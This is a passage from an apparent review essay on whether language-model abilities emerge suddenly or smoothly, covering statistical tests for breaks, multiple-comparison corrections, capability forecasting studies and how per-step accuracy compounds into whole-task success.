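The comparison is meaningless with too few model sizes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) predicted gradual improvement in judging emotions and stated in advance that a break would refute the prediction, which is good practice. It then fitted straight lines to three sizes of Qwen3.5 and took mediocre fits as a sign of jumps. Three points can miss a line because of a jump, a gentle curve or ordinary noise. The bend formula above has four adjustable numbers, so it would fit any three points exactly.

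A fair comparison accounts for the researcher having chosen the x₀ that fits the results best. The researcher can generate thousands of artificial sets of results from the fitted smooth curve, with the same scatter between runs as the real ones, and find the break that fits best in each. If adding a break improves the fit as much as it does for the real results in fewer than 1 in 20 artificial sets, the smooth curve is probably wrong.

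The most convincing check is to train new models at sizes between those already tested. Suppose a score rises by 40 points between 10 and 100 billion parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters splits that gap in half on a log scale. If the rise is steady, each half will contain about 20 points, and after two more rounds of splitting, each gap will contain about 5. If there is a jump, one gap will still contain nearly all 40 points, even when the models on either side differ in size by only a third.

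This check can mislead if there is only one run at each size. If runs either succeed or fail, a failure will always sit next to a success somewhere in the gap, however finely the researcher divides it. It is better to do several runs at each size and track the share that succeed, along with the average scores of the successful and failed runs.

### Looking at thousands of curves

Anyone who examines enough graphs will find some that jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this problem at the end of the mirage paper. They estimated that BIG-Bench has about 10⁶ combinations of task, metric and model family, based on at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to 88,000, which is probably still too high because BIG-Bench as a whole has only 39 preferred metrics and a single task is unlikely to use them all.

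Their point still holds after the correction. If 1 smooth curve in 1,000 looks like a jump by chance, 88,000 curves would produce 88 false jumps. With three metrics per task, there would be 6,600 curves and about seven false jumps.

Researchers usually correct for multiple comparisons by dividing the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model needs 33 right answers to beat guessing at the 5% level. If a researcher checks 88,000 such results and wants only a 5% risk of even one false alarm, the requirement rises to about 49. This correction is stricter than necessary when many of the results come from the same models and questions, because those results aren't independent.

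Luck of this kind can explain small jumps on small tests, such as the one with 32 logical arguments. It can't explain the jumps on MMLU, where three model families rose far above chance on thousands of questions. In doubtful cases, a researcher can look for possible jumps with half of the questions and confirm them with the other half. This guards against lucky questions, but ruling out a lucky seed requires new training runs.

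### Forecasting the larger model

Wei's definition requires an emergent ability to be unpredictable. The direct test of this is to write down a prediction before the larger model exists and then check it. A good forecast would show that the ability was predictable, but not that the curve is smooth.

Snell and colleagues attempted this for abilities that are still at chance level. They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they trained a model further on examples of a task, it rose above chance at a weaker stage of pre-training than it would with prompting alone, and more examples moved that point further. They fitted

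accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where E is the loss at which improvement begins. They let E depend on D, the number of training examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Finally, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a forecast for models without extra training. They located the start of improvement to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tests they tried, using only the 3-billion-parameter model's checkpoints.

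They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, a forecast worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from earlier checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed narrowly between two that succeeded.

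The results are less convincing than a blind forecast because the larger models already existed, and Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same four tests. They made one real prediction, that Llama 2 models would begin to solve the APPS programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could check the prediction.

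In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a model an expert's worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each token. One measure was whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 possible proxies for skill.

They used these to forecast the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on ten multiple-choice tests. The forecasts used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On five of the ten tests, though, one of the simpler methods came closer. On OpenBookQA, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was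 almost exactly right.

All of this comes from one training run of one model, so it doesn't show that the method works across model sizes. On hard reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast only the proxy, not the accuracy. They also chose each proxy because it followed a smooth curve well in early training. That makes sense for forecasting, but it means the proxies' smoothness is no evidence that abilities improve smoothly.

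Howe's experiments come closest to a blind test, though on a much smaller scale. They used an early sign, an attention head that attends to the previous token, to predict when a model would become able to copy a repeated sequence. Howe's fixed rule was that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 training steps after the sign reached a set level. This held in all ten new runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

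Howe also checked for false alarms, which most forecasting studies leave out. The rule gave no false alarms on networks that could never learn to copy because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. But when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm on all ten runs where copying was impossible. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave none. These forecasts concern when an ability appears in training rather than at what model size, but a forecast for a larger model needs the same check, because a method that predicts emergence for every task will look accurate if researchers try it only on tasks where the ability did emerge.

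### When only the whole task counts

The strongest objection to focusing on graded scores is the one Wei raised about arithmetic, that people need the whole answer to be right. The same is true of software, where a patch that is 95% correct may be worth nothing. Hu and colleagues take the same view of exact match, and Snell and colleagues add that in many practical and policy settings the measure of interest may itself be discontinuous. If so, it matters little in practice that a graded score improves smoothly while that measure jumps.

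The objection is right about what to measure in the end. A test should always report how often the model completes the whole task. But the graded score explains that figure and can give warning of it. Take a job with 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the result and errors are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Whole job done, one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
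| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 95% | 8% | 55% |
| 98% | 36% | 99% |
| 99% | 61% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows that the point at which a model becomes useful depends partly on how it is used. If a user can easily check results and try again, as with a program that has automatic tests, a model with 95% accuracy per step is worth having. If one failure would do serious damage, even 99% may be too low. The same applies to misuse. At 90% per step, an attacker who needs only one success has a 95% chance of succeeding within about 580 independent attempts, but a safety test that tries 100 such jobs once each would most likely record no successes.

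A smooth graded score gives warning of a jump only if someone uses it to make a forecast, and forecasts so far cover only small increases in scale. For abilities still at chance level, Snell and colleagues could forecast performance only up to about four times the compute. By comparison, GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2.
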